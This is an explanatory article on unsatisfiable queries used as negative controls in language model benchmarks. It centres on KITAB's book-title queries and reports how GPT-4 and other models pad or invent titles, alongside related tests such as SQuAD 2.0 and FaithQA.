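# Unsatisfiable queries as negative controls in language model benchmarks

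## What is an unsatisfiable query, and what does it control for?

An unsatisfiable query is a request that nothing can satisfy. Researchers deliberately include such requests in benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known right answers) for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One example is "List all books by Gabriel García Márquez whose English titles start with the letter Q". *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of book queries, lists about thirty titles by García Márquez, and none starts with Q. The right answer is an empty list or a statement that no such book exists.

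A constraint is a condition that every item in the answer must meet. In the example, the author must be García Márquez and the title must start with Q. The correct list is the set of items in the benchmark's data that meet all the constraints, and a query is unsatisfiable when its correct list is empty. "Unsatisfiable" also describes requests that nobody could meet, such as a request for a program whose existence would contradict a theorem. The book query is unsatisfiable only relative to the data. If a publisher brought out a García Márquez story called *Quicksand* next year, the query would have a real answer but would remain unsatisfiable in the benchmark until the story was added to the data.

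A model might reply with an invented answer, an item that doesn't exist, such as *Quinine and Ashes*, a title García Márquez never used. Much of the literature calls this a hallucination or a fabrication. Or the model might reply with *Love in the Time of Cholera*, a real book by the right author that starts with the wrong letter. Both replies are padding, which means entries in a list beyond the true items. Padding need not be invented. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked a model to list the requests in an email that contained exactly one, but the output format required at least three. The model returned the request, a second sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

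Abstention means saying that no answer exists or is known. It is the right response to the Q query, but it would be a mistake on a query for titles that start with L, because *Leaf Storm* and *Living to Tell the Tale* are correct answers.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test case in which a sound procedure should find nothing, so any finding reveals an error. For example, a chemist who measures lead in river water also runs pure water through the same instrument. If the instrument shows lead in the pure water, something other than the river is producing the reading.

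Epidemiologists, who often have to observe people without experimenting on them, borrowed the idea from the laboratory. Suppose people vaccinated against influenza die less often in winter than unvaccinated people. The vaccine may have saved them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. An epidemiologist can then compare how often each group breaks bones, which no influenza vaccine prevents. If the vaccinated group also breaks fewer bones, the groups differ in some other way, which may also explain part of the lower death rate.

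*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch and colleagues with popularizing the term "negative control" in epidemiology and adopts their definition, which has two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study. It must also share the bias structure of the variable it stands in for, so that hidden influences that could distort the main result can also distort the control. A rival approach, which Bots and colleagues attribute to Schuemie and colleagues, uses a large number of controls to estimate the typical size of the systematic error instead of checking each control for shared biases.

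In a benchmark, the empty correct list corresponds to the missing causal link. The shared bias is easier to neglect. It requires that whatever leads a model to wrong entries on ordinary queries can also affect its answer to the empty one. The Q query is a reasonable control in this respect because it has the same author and wording as a query about L, except for one letter. A request for the collected novels of a teapot also has no correct entries, but a model might abstain because the request is absurd, so its success wouldn't show how it handles ordinary book queries.

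A control can also mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, a methods paper, warns that such controls may lack both specificity and sensitivity. A false finding may come from a different bias than the one the researcher had in mind, and a clean result may come from two biases that cancel out. A benchmark made up only of unsatisfiable queries can give a clean but worthless result, because a model that replies "nothing fits" to everything would score perfectly. Designers therefore add solvable controls, which are nearly identical queries that do have a correct answer, and count abstention on those as over-refusal.

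Which query is a negative control depends on what the procedure is supposed to detect. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for recommendations, tests whether a model notices a faulty premise in the request, so its negative controls are valid requests, in which the model should find no fault. Eleven models wrongly reported a fault in 24 of 4,400 responses to valid requests. When a query asks a model to find items, the negative control is a query that no item satisfies.

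### Invented items in questionnaires

Survey researchers had the same problem with human respondents. People like to seem well informed, and a researcher who asks "Do you know this author?" usually can't check a yes. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) trace the solution to Phillips and Clancy, who in 1972 asked consumer survey respondents how familiar they were with items that did not exist, so that any claim of familiarity was false.

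Paulhus and colleagues' questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, from fine arts to consumer products, and respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. Three of the fifteen items in each category are foils, which the researchers made up to look like plausible members of the category. A claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know a foil is a false alarm. Comparing the two separates knowledge from a general readiness to say yes, because a respondent who claims to know everything scores every possible hit but also thirty false alarms. Stanovich and Cunningham had used a simpler method in 1992. They gave respondents a list of authors, half of them foils, and subtracted the rate of claims for the foils from the rate for the real names.

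Foils are useful because the truth is known: anyone who claims to know an organisation that does not exist is wrong. Other questionnaires use statements such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone" to detect flattering self-descriptions, but a few respondents who agree may be telling the truth.

A false alarm proves that a person's claim to know something is false, but not why they made it. Franzen and Mader (2019), in *Do Phantom Questions Measure Social Desirability?*, analysed the answers of 365 students in Bern to questions with fictitious options, some of them easy to confuse with real things (the "WIO", for instance, looks much like the WHO). Over-claiming did not correlate with other signs of a wish to look good, for any question or combination of questions, as it should have if that wish were the cause. Students who over-claimed tended to know less. There is no reason to expect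 an invented book title from a language model to be more informative about its cause.

### Why designers add them

A wrong answer to a solvable question may be a slip or a fabrication, and its wrongness alone does not show which. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) makes this distinction for computer programs. It calls a defect in an otherwise grounded program a code error, and reserves "code hallucination" for a program that relies on something that does not exist or cannot hold. The practical test is whether a flawless debugger could repair the program while keeping the libraries, algorithms and claims on which it rests. The debugger could correct an off-by-one boundary in a sorting routine, but it could not repair a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, because that module does not exist. An automatic test records a failure in both cases. When the task itself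 is impossible, this ambiguity disappears because every attempted solution is ungrounded.

The gain is smaller for lists. The correct answer to the Q query is an empty list, so every entry in a reply is wrong, but someone still has to look up what kind of error each one is. *Love in the Time of Cholera* would be a failure to check the letter, and *Quinine and Ashes* would be an invented title.

If a model answers an ordinary query with a García Márquez title that the scorer's catalogue lacks, the model may have made it up, or the people who compiled the catalogue may have missed a book. On an unsatisfiable query, a scorer can mark an item wrong without a complete catalogue of true answers. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ask models about things that do not exist. Any information a model provides about such a thing is a hallucination by definition, so the scorer only has to decide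 whether the model abstained. The book query takes more work, because somebody had to use a good catalogue to establish that no title starts with Q, but the designer does this once per query instead of once per reply.

Ordinary lists also make padding look harmless. A model that returns twenty true titles and one false one has a precision (the share of its entries that are right) of 95 percent, which most people would call good. When the correct list is empty, that one false title is the entire answer. For documents that hold fewer items than the request demands, Barali and Paudel apply the general rule that a correct output lists the true items and stops, or marks the list as short. An unsatisfiable query is the extreme case of this rule, since the correct output lists no books even though the prompt contains the words "list all books".

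Dasu and colleagues give another reason. Questions from public benchmarks end up on the web with their answers, and models train on web text. If a question asks about a package that does not exist, there is no correct solution for a model to memorise. This protection probably weakens once the question becomes well known as a trap. Jung and Gonen describe a procedure for generating new non-existent terms, partly so that nobody has to rely on a fixed set.

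### Four forms

Designers build unsatisfiable queries in four main ways, which differ in what makes the answer empty.

The García Márquez query filters a finite dataset using constraints that no item in it satisfies. A computer can confirm this by running the filter, though only for the dataset as it stands.

In a reading test, a passage takes the place of the collection. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes a paragraph on American wildlife law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the paragraph does not give the name. The treaty presumably has one, but a system that supplied it from another source would get no credit, because the test is about what the passage supports. Some of these questions resemble the empty filter because they set a condition that nothing in the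 passage meets. For example, one passage describes Union troops who left Jacksonville, fought a battle, and returned to hold the city for the rest of the American Civil War, and the question is after which battle they left Jacksonville for good.

Jung and Gonen ask about things that do not exist anywhere. They recombine pieces of real names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discard every candidate that occurs in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Some of their prompts ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does and ask where it happened or when it was established. Absence from a collection this large is good evidence that something does not exist, but not proof. A Civil War historian could take one of their generated names, "Battle for Wagner", to mean the fighting over Fort Wagner in 1863.

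Some unsatisfiable queries request something impossible. Dasu and colleagues requested a program that counts the distinct items in a data stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many distinct items appear. A mathematical lower bound rules this out. They also requested two locks that every part of a program takes in the same order, while one part takes A then B and another takes B then A. These queries are permanently unsatisfiable because a proof or a plain contradiction rules out any valid answer. The same benchmark includes requests for software packages that nobody has published, which can become satisfiable if someone registers the name. Anyone may do so, and attackers have a motive to, since developers who follow a model's advice would then install the attackers' code.

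All four forms call for abstention, but many questions that call for abstention are satisfiable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, which is close to asking about something that does not exist. Others are underspecified, subjective, or dependent on outdated information. An underspecified question may have a good answer once the user clarifies it, so, unlike a Q title, an answer to it is not wrong by construction.

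### From "NIL" to SQuAD 2.0

The practice predates current language models. In 2001, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of contests for search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested question answering for the third year. According to Ellen Voorhees's overview in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), the organisers wanted to make the test more realistic and difficult, so they stopped guaranteeing that the document collection held an answer to each question. A system could reply "NIL" when it found none. QUANTUM, the University of Montreal's entry, looked for a sharp drop in score among the candidate answers to detect these cases.

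Even then, it was hard to be sure that a question had no answer in the collection. *Main Task* (2002), NIST's data page for the contest, reports 49 questions with no known correct answer there. For some other questions, the assessors found no answer when they prepared the test, but participants later found correct ones.

Many later reading tests went back to guaranteeing that the text answered every question. The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) did this, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed some of the apparent skill of high-scoring systems to it, because a system could pick the words that seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported them. For SQuAD 2.0, they paid crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs did not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had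 to contain a decoy of the same type as the requested answer. For a question asking the name of a 1937 treaty, the decoy is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

These requirements supply the shared bias that a negative control needs. Without a decoy, a system that only matches types of answer would find no candidate and abstain for the wrong reason. The decoys misled both people and machines, with about half of each group's wrong answers to the unanswerable questions being exactly the decoy. The best system reached an F1 score (overlap with the right answer, out of 100) of 66.3, against 89.5 for humans. The same design had scored 85.8 on the old version, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on the new one. When the researchers substituted software-generated unanswerable questions, the best scores were at least 15 points higher.

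Rajpurkar and colleagues made SQuAD 2.0 the primary benchmark on the official SQuAD leaderboard, and unanswerable questions became a standard part of reading comprehension. But answers in SQuAD 2.0 are single stretches of text, and TREC 2001 included "NIL" replies in its main task but had a separate task for lists. KITAB's book queries combine lists with the possibility of no answer, since the correct answer to each query is a list that may be empty.

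## How does KITAB build and use unsatisfiable queries?

KITAB, a dataset that Abdin and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, contains 12,989 queries. Each is a request for the books by a named author that meet one or two further constraints. Whether a query is unsatisfiable depends on how the researchers compiled that author's list of books.

### The book lists

The 611 authors come from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and their books come from Open Library, an online catalogue. Even the least-known authors have at least five distinct books in Open Library.

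The researchers cleaned the catalogue's records extensively. The prompts ask for English titles, so the researchers kept books tagged as English and ran untagged ones through a language detection service. They removed books with more than two authors, since most of these are anthologies. They also caught titles listed under the wrong author by checking the author's name against Wikidata.

Next they merged records whose titles matched at 80 percent or more, or where one title contained the other, as with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid*. The merged book keeps its earliest publication year and every variant of its title, so this one counts as ending in both "h" and "d". Keeping the variants makes it less likely that a query has no answers only because the catalogue recorded the longer title. Some errors remained after the cleaning. For example, the list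 for García Márquez has both "100 Years of Solitude" and "One hundred years of solitude".

### Eight types of constraint

Every query fixes the author. The other constraints are of eight types. Seven apply to the title: it must start with a given letter, end with a given letter, have a given number of words, contain a human name, contain no human name, contain a city name, or contain no city name. The eighth requires the book's publication year to fall within a given range.

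To write ordinary queries, the researchers worked backwards from the books. *Love in the Time of Cholera* (1985), for example, yields "starts with L", "ends with a", "has six words" and a five-year range that includes 1985. Each constraint therefore has at least one answer, the book it came from. This method generates too many constraints, so the researchers kept a random 15 percent of those about first and last letters and 50 percent of those about word counts. This left 8,239 queries with one book constraint and 4,750 that combine two constraints, each of which is met by at least one book.

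A query made this way from a single book can never be empty. The researchers therefore had to add the unsatisfiable ones on purpose.

### Constrainedness

Abdin and colleagues measure how selective a query is by its constrainedness, the share of an author's books that the constraints exclude. If the data include N books by the author and S of them meet the constraints, constrainedness is 1 − S/N.

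KITAB lists 31 titles for García Márquez. Two end in "a", *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, so the query for titles that end in "a" has a constrainedness of 1 − 2/31, or about 0.94. Three titles start with L, which gives 1 − 3/31, or about 0.90. None starts with Q, which gives 1 − 0/31 = 1. Queries for titles without a city name have a constrainedness near 0, because most titles don't mention a city.

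Constrainedness depends on which books count as candidates, and KITAB counts only the author's own. If N were the number of books ever published, even "list all books by García Márquez" would have a constrainedness close to 1. Abdin and colleagues raise this possibility because the models they tested gave more irrelevant titles when asked for all of an author's books than when asked for books that met an extra constraint. The choice of N doesn't affect unsatisfiable queries, because constrainedness is 1 whenever S is zero.

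Queries with higher constrainedness aren't always harder. GPT-4 did worse as constrainedness rose for most constraint types, but it did better for last letters and city names, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Unsatisfiable queries are therefore not necessarily the hardest. It is fairer to compare them with queries of the same type that have exactly one answer, which have a constrainedness of about 0.97 for an author with 31 books.

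### Adding queries with no answer

KITAB includes unsatisfiable constraints of each type. One example is a starting letter chosen at random from those that no title in the set begins with. García Márquez's list leaves 14 such letters, including common ones like B, D, P and R as well as Q, X and Z. A random choice will therefore often produce a query that looks like any other. This helps in a negative control, since a model might abstain on X merely because few English titles start with it.

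Abdin and colleagues do not describe the procedure for the other types, but a designer could choose a word count that none of the author's titles has, or a five-year period in which the author published no books. The two negated types can be made unsatisfiable for fewer authors. For example, "contains no human name" is unsatisfiable only for an author whose every title contains one.

KITAB probably has about 694 unsatisfiable queries, or 5.3 percent of the dataset. The appendix gives an unsatisfiable share of 7.99 percent when describing the 8,239 queries with one book constraint, which implies about 658 unsatisfiable queries. The main text gives the same figure just before the totals for the whole dataset, so a reader could take it as a share of all 12,989 queries, or about 1,038. The appendix reading is more likely because KITAB reports a separate figure for queries with two book constraints,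 of which 0.76 percent, or about 36, are jointly unsatisfiable. The released data include the correct list for every query, so anyone can check the total by counting the empty lists.

### The prompts

Abdin and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. For queries with one book constraint they used three main prompts:

- **No context.** The prompt gives the author's name, birth year and the constraint, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training.
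- **Supplied list.** The prompt also contains every title KITAB has for the author, with publication dates. This imitates a search system that has already found all the relevant books, so that the model only has to filter them.
- **Self-retrieved list.** The model first writes down all the author's books under the heading "All Books", then selects the ones that fit and puts them under "Final Output".

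All three prompts include instructions to think step by step and give a short reason for each book. They end with an output template, a numbered list from 1 to N in which each line has a reason followed by a title. The model must end its answer with this list. The template has no line for the case where no book fits.

This matters mainly on unsatisfiable queries, where a model that follows the template will write a line 1, and any title it puts there is wrong. To abstain, it has to leave the list blank or write something like "none" where the template has a title. A false title could mean that the model took the book to be a real match, or only that it filled in the template. In Barali and Paudel's email experiment, the required format led a model to list a sign-off as a request, which shows that the second explanation should be taken seriously.

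KITAB's prompts put less pressure than that on the model to list books. They set no minimum number of books, and they include a reminder that every book in the list must meet all the criteria, which is trivially true of an empty list. The model also reasons step by step before giving the list, so it can explain there that no book fits. A designer could measure the template's effect by running the unsatisfiable queries twice, the second time with an instruction to write "none" if no book qualifies. Abdin and colleagues report no such comparison.

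KITAB also reports a smaller test that includes unsatisfiable queries. The test used 200 satisfiable queries and ran each one twice with the supplied-list prompt. In the first run, the list contained one book that met the constraint. In the second, it contained a different book by the same author that did not, so the correct answer was an empty list. Half of the 400 prompts are therefore in effect negative controls, each paired with a solvable prompt that differs only in the book.

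GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of these prompts and GPT-3.5 on 69 percent. On the roughly 60 prompts about publication years, GPT-4's accuracy was 100 percent. It must therefore have left the book out in all of the roughly 30 cases where the year was wrong, so the template evidently didn't force it to name something. For city names, its accuracy was only 56 percent, little better than the 50 percent it would have got by listing the book every time. The researchers give one accuracy figure for both halves together, so it's unclear whether GPT-4 more often listed books wrongly or left them out wrongly. Also, judging one title given in the prompt is easier than searching memory for titles that might start with Q.

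### What GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 returned

The main results for queries with one book constraint combine satisfiable and unsatisfiable queries. The first three columns of figures break down the titles the models returned and may not sum to 100 because of rounding.

| Model and prompt | Irrelevant | By the author, but breaks the constraint | Meets the constraint | Share of correct titles found | Fully correct answers |
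|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no context | 26% | 24% | 51% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4, self-retrieved list | 33% | 19% | 49% | 26% | 8% |
| GPT-4, supplied list | 0% | 21% | 78% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, no context | 20% | 36% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, self-retrieved list | 44% | 30% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, supplied list | 0% | 32% | 68% | 47% | 15% |

A title is "irrelevant" if it matches nothing on KITAB's list for the author. It may be invented or a real book by someone else. Abdin and colleagues avoid calling these titles hallucinations, because telling the two apart would require a catalogue of every book ever written. They did come across many titles that did not appear in a web search.

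Supplying the list removed nearly all the irrelevant titles, as expected when the model can copy from the prompt. It helped much less with filtering, and about a fifth of GPT-4's titles still broke the constraint. When asked for García Márquez titles that end in "a" and given all 31 titles, GPT-4 returned *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, neither of which ends in "a", and missed the two that do.

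The same unsatisfiable query is therefore a different negative control under each prompt. When the prompt supplies a list of titles, a wrong entry in the answer will almost always be a real title that the model failed to check properly, whereas without the list the model may also name a book that the author never wrote.

The kind of error also varies with the constraint. When GPT-4 had no list and the constraint was a first letter, 41 percent of its titles were irrelevant, the highest rate for any constraint type, and only 9 percent were real titles by the author with the wrong letter. When the constraint was a last letter, 23 percent were irrelevant and 54 percent were by the author but had the wrong letter. A model writes a title from left to right, so it can start with the required letter and continue with anything plausible. Abdin and colleagues explain the difficulty of last-letter queries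 by the need to plan several words ahead. If the pattern holds for unsatisfiable queries, a model is more likely to answer the Q query with an invented title such as *Quinine and Ashes* than with a real one such as *Love in the Time of Cholera*.

Models also returned more irrelevant titles for less famous authors. The researchers measured fame by sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia editions and related sites with a page on the author. Irrelevant titles were common for authors with ten sitelinks or fewer, but the rate dropped quickly as sitelinks increased and then levelled off. An unsatisfiable query about an obscure author is therefore probably a harder test than one about García Márquez.

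### How self-retrieval brought in false titles

Asking a model to recall all of an author's books before filtering them raised GPT-4's share of irrelevant titles from 26 percent with the no-context prompt to 33 percent, and more than doubled GPT-3.5's. Most of the errors arose in the first step, where 42 percent of the titles that GPT-4 listed as the author's complete works were irrelevant, as were 47 percent of GPT-3.5's. Filtering then removed only some of these titles.

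The constraint also seems to have influenced the first step, in which the model lists all the books. The prompt states the constraint before this step, so the model can favor titles that satisfy it. Abdin and colleagues noticed that models sometimes listed irrelevant books that would later satisfy the constraint.

One KITAB example asks for books by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, who wrote about Latin American politics, with titles that start with V. KITAB has nine titles for Fitzgibbon, and only *Visual Outline of Latin American History* fits, so the query is satisfiable, with a constrainedness of about 0.89. GPT-4 listed six books, none of which Fitzgibbon wrote. The first two, "Vatican and the Kremlin" and "Vatican in World Politics", start with V. The other four don't, but they stay on the same subject, the Catholic Church and the regimes in Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

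GPT-4 did not mention the one correct title. Its reply would presumably have been much the same if Fitzgibbon had not written that book, which would have made the query unsatisfiable.

In another example, GPT-4 had to list books by Johnston McCulley, who created Zorro, with a human name in the title. This query also had a correct answer, *The Mark of Zorro*, which GPT-4 gave first. Its list started with three real McCulley titles, the third of them "Crimson Clown". It then turned into a long series of variations, including "Crimson Clowns Triumph", "Crimson Clowns Victory", "Crimson Clowns Yielding" and "Crimson Clowns Zeal", before breaking down into strings such as "zestlessnesslessness".

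### The missing score

Abdin and colleagues report results by constraint type, author popularity and constrainedness, but give no separate score for unsatisfiable queries. The plots of performance against constrainedness are the closest substitute, since every unsatisfiable query has a constrainedness of exactly 1. However, the plots group queries into bins, and a bin that covers a range up to 1 also includes solvable queries, such as those with one correct title out of 31. Abdin and colleagues do not single out the unsatisfiable queries when they discuss the plots.

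The averages don't show how well models handled the unsatisfiable queries. If about 8 percent of the queries are unsatisfiable and each query counts equally, a model that went from failing all of them to passing all of them would gain at most eight percentage points. With a supplied list, GPT-4 gave fully correct answers to 31 percent of the queries. Correct abstentions could account for anywhere from none to a quarter of those answers. Their contribution also depends on whether the scoring gave any credit for an empty answer, because the share of correct titles found is zero divided by zero when no titles satisfy the query.

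### Later runs

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) used KITAB again in *EUREKA*, a large comparison of models by Microsoft Research. They tested nine language models from five families with 34,217 prompts, the number that results from running the one-constraint queries under all three conditions and the two-constraint queries under two.

For queries with one book constraint and no context, between 20.5 and 41.8 percent of each model's titles were irrelevant. No model gave a fully correct answer to more than 3.6 percent of the queries. With a supplied list, irrelevant titles fell below 2 percent for every model, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest share of fully correct answers, at 39.6 percent. For the GPT-4 version in this test, 24.5 percent of titles were irrelevant with no context and 32.1 percent with a self-retrieved list, close to the 26 and 33 percent in the original study.

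Self-retrieval raised the share of irrelevant titles for six of the nine models but lowered it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B. The largest drop was for Llama 3.1 70B, from 31.2 to 25.7 percent. GPT-4's turn towards the Vatican in the Fitzgibbon case is therefore not an unavoidable result of the prompt.

Microsoft's *Eureka*, a summary for a wider audience, reports "irrelevant and fabricated information" at rates above 20 percent. That figure is an upper limit on fabrication, since it also includes real books by other authors. *Eureka* doesn't report a separate score for unsatisfiable queries either, though they could have given a cleaner measure. Balachandran and colleagues did publish their code and evaluation logs, so another researcher could count how many replies to unsatisfiable queries contained a title.

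In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (April 2025), Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues ran KITAB on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They compared Microsoft's small Phi-4 model with two versions of it trained to reason, and with OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o. They used only the queries with one book constraint and reported precision and recall (the share of correct titles found).

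| Model | Precision, no context | Recall, no context | Precision, supplied list | Recall, supplied list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.3% | 8.2% | 88.5% | 68.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 23.2% | 4.9% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.6% | 6.3% | 93.6% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini | 37.9% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 20.3% | 84.7% | 69.2% |

With the list in the prompt, the reasoning models filtered better than GPT-4o. Without it, they did much worse. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* tentatively attributes the Phi models' drop to their small size. No KITAB results for 2026 models seem to have been published, so the existing ones are weak evidence about current systems.

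Training Phi-4 to reason raised its precision and lowered its recall when it was given no context. The model may have become more likely to abstain when it could identify no suitable book, or it may simply have written shorter lists. Precision and recall averaged over all queries do not show which explanation is right. Comparing how often the model abstains on unsatisfiable queries and on similar solvable ones would test this more directly.

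## What happens when two constraints can each be met but not both together?

KITAB lists three García Márquez titles that start with L: *Leaf Storm* (1955), *Love in the Time of Cholera* (1985) and *Living to Tell the Tale* (2002). It also lists five of his books from 1990 to 1994, including *Strange Pilgrims* (1992). No book is in both groups, so a query for his titles that start with L and came out between 1990 and 1994 has no answer, although each constraint can be met alone.

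Let A be the set of the author's books that meet one constraint and B the set that meet the other. The query is jointly unsatisfiable when A and B each contain at least one book but their intersection, A ∩ B, is empty. The query for titles that start with Q is also unsatisfiable, but there a single constraint excludes every book.

Queries with two constraints that can be met separately but not together make good negative controls. When such a query asks for a work by a particular author, a model that can recall the author's real titles may answer with one that meets only one constraint. The designer can also ask for each constraint alone, which gives two solvable controls without writing new constraints.

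### Contradictions and accidents

Some constraints contradict each other whatever the data. For example, no email can have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Other constraints conflict only because nothing happens to meet both. García Márquez could have published a book with a title starting with L in 1992, but he didn't. A model can detect the first kind of conflict from the request alone, but to detect the second kind it needs to know the facts, in this case when his books with titles starting with L were published.

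When two constraints in a KITAB query can each be met but not both together, the conflict is probably almost always accidental rather than logical. Each two-constraint query combines two different types of constraint, and the only types that contradict each other are "contains a human name" and "contains no human name", and the equivalent pair for city names.

Some designers remove clashes from their benchmarks. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a test of combined writing constraints in which software rejects nine pairs outright, such as a demand for digits and a ban on them. Other pairs clash only in particular settings, and the software checks for those too. *SEQUOR* (2026) kept a set of constraints only if at least 70 percent of the tasks tried with it yielded an answer that three judges accepted as meeting every constraint, which left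 948 sets.

The nine rejected pairs could serve as negative controls, since a short argument shows that nobody can satisfy both constraints in any of them. The sets that failed the SEQUOR test would need more work before they could be used this way, because a search can miss an answer that exists.

### How often two constraints miss each other

Suppose an author has written 30 books, of which 3 have titles starting with a given letter and 6 came out in a given five-year window. If first letters are unrelated to publication dates, each of the 3 books has a 6/30 chance of falling in the window, so the expected overlap is 3 × 6/30 = 0.6 books.

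There is no overlap if all three titles come from the 24 books outside the window. The chance of that is

(24 · 23 · 22) / (30 · 29 · 28) = 12,144 / 24,360 ≈ 0.50.

A designer who paired such constraints at random would get an empty list about half the time. The chance rises to 80 percent if only one title fits the letter and falls to about 7 percent if ten do.

A title's first letter and its publication date aren't always independent. KITAB's list for Michael Scott has 33 books. Five start with I, all with titles like *Irish Hero Tales*, and six came out from 2008 to 2012. If letter and date were independent, there would be a 34 percent chance that no book met both constraints. No book does, because the "Irish" books date from 1983 to 1994 and most of the later ones are fantasy novels. When an author's similar titles cluster in time like this, more of the possible date ranges contain none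 of them.

### Why KITAB has so few

Only 0.76 percent of KITAB's two-constraint queries are jointly unsatisfiable, compared with half in the worked example. KITAB's roughly 36 such queries are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

The sampling rules probably explain the difference. Abdin and colleagues sampled combinations of constraints by how many books they matched. They kept 25 percent of the combinations of a first letter and a year range that matched more than one book. Of the remaining combinations, they kept 5 percent of those that matched a single book and 10 percent of those that matched more than two. They give no rate for combinations that matched nothing, so the few in the dataset may have entered some other way.

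This explanation is an inference, but the averages fit it. KITAB's two-constraint queries have a mean constrainedness of 0.87, so on average they match 13 percent of an author's books, or about four out of 30. In the worked example, the expected number of matching books is 0.6. Loose constraints such as "contains no city name" explain part of the difference.

### Results with two constraints

Abdin and colleagues found that models did worse with two constraints than with one:

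| Model and prompt | Returned titles that meet every constraint | Correct titles found | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, supplied list | 78% → 54% | 70% → 52% | 31% → 19% |
| GPT-4, no context | 51% → 34% | 24% → 12% | 8% → 6% |
| GPT-3.5, supplied list | 68% → 40% | 47% → 36% | 15% → 7% |
| GPT-3.5, no context | 44% → 15% | 16% → 12% | 7% → 0% |

Some of GPT-4's fall from 78 to 54 percent would occur even if it handled each constraint as well as before, so the whole fall should not be read as a failure to combine constraints. If 78 percent of titles pass one check, and a second, equally hard check is independent of it, about 61 percent pass both.

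The two-constraint queries also use a different mix of constraints. Last-letter constraints, which were very difficult for GPT-4, appear in 6 percent of the one-constraint queries but 38 percent of the two-constraint ones. When GPT-4 was given a list to choose from, only 31 percent of its titles met a last-letter constraint that was the query's only constraint. It would be fairer to compare each two-constraint query with the same two constraints posed separately, which anyone could do with the released data.

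A second constraint can also increase the share of irrelevant titles. When the only constraint was a city name in the title and GPT-4 had no list, 12 percent of its titles were irrelevant. In two-constraint queries that included a city name, 57 percent were, though there were only 197 such queries. GPT-4 may have invented titles that fit both constraints because it knew of no real ones.

### Diagnosing a wrong answer

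A wrong title in reply to the query about L and 1990–1994 can be one of four kinds:

- ***Love in the Time of Cholera*** meets only the letter constraint.
- ***Strange Pilgrims*** meets only the date constraint.
- ***Chronicle of a Death Foretold*** (1981) meets neither.
- ***Lanterns over Macondo*** would be an invented title.

KITAB's published figures count the first three kinds together as books by the author that break a constraint, so they don't show which constraint the model missed. The model's stated reasons can help explain the error. If GPT-4 lists *Love in the Time of Cholera* and dates it to 1991, it has the date wrong, but if it gives 1985 and lists the book anyway, it has failed to apply the constraint.

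Asking for each constraint separately is a more systematic test. Suppose a model includes *Love in the Time of Cholera* in its answer to the joint query. If it also lists the book both when asked for titles beginning with L and when asked for books from 1990 to 1994, the joint answer follows from its mistake about the date. If it lists the book only when asked for titles beginning with L, it has failed to intersect its own two lists.

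The lists may be incomplete, so a book's absence from one answer doesn't show that the model would reject it. Asking the model directly about the book's date would settle this. An empty reply needs the same check, because a model that recalls no L titles will abstain for the wrong reason.

In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) studied dropped constraints using FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for three Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe. It listed Ferdinand Magellan, while noting that he was born in Portugal. Hao and colleagues count this as dropping the constraint "Spanish". On a strict reading, Magellan also fails the other constraint, because he died in the Philippines before the voyage was complete.

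Hao and colleagues tested seven models on factual questions with several constraints. GPT-4o, one of the seven, graded the answers. The share of answers that met every constraint ranged from 20 percent for Mistral-7B to 57 percent for Llama 3 70B. Hao and colleagues conclude that performance falls as constraints are added. Their figures mostly support this, since questions with more than four constraints had lower scores in 16 of 21 comparisons by model and topic.

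Between 30 and 64 percent of GPT-4o's flawed answers, depending on topic and difficulty, were factually accurate but didn't fit the request, so a fact-checker would miss them. Models often gave an answer, especially a famous name, with a note that it might not satisfy the query. When two constraints can't be met together, the most likely wrong answer may therefore be a well-known item that meets one of them. A note about the mismatch makes the answer less misleading to a reader, but an automatic scorer that checks only the list will ignore the note.

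In other FaithQA tasks, the researchers removed a required document, such as one of three articles to compare. The correct response was to point out that it was missing. The share of faultless responses on these tasks ranged from 4 to 29 percent. Some models invented the missing article.

### What a helpful "none" says

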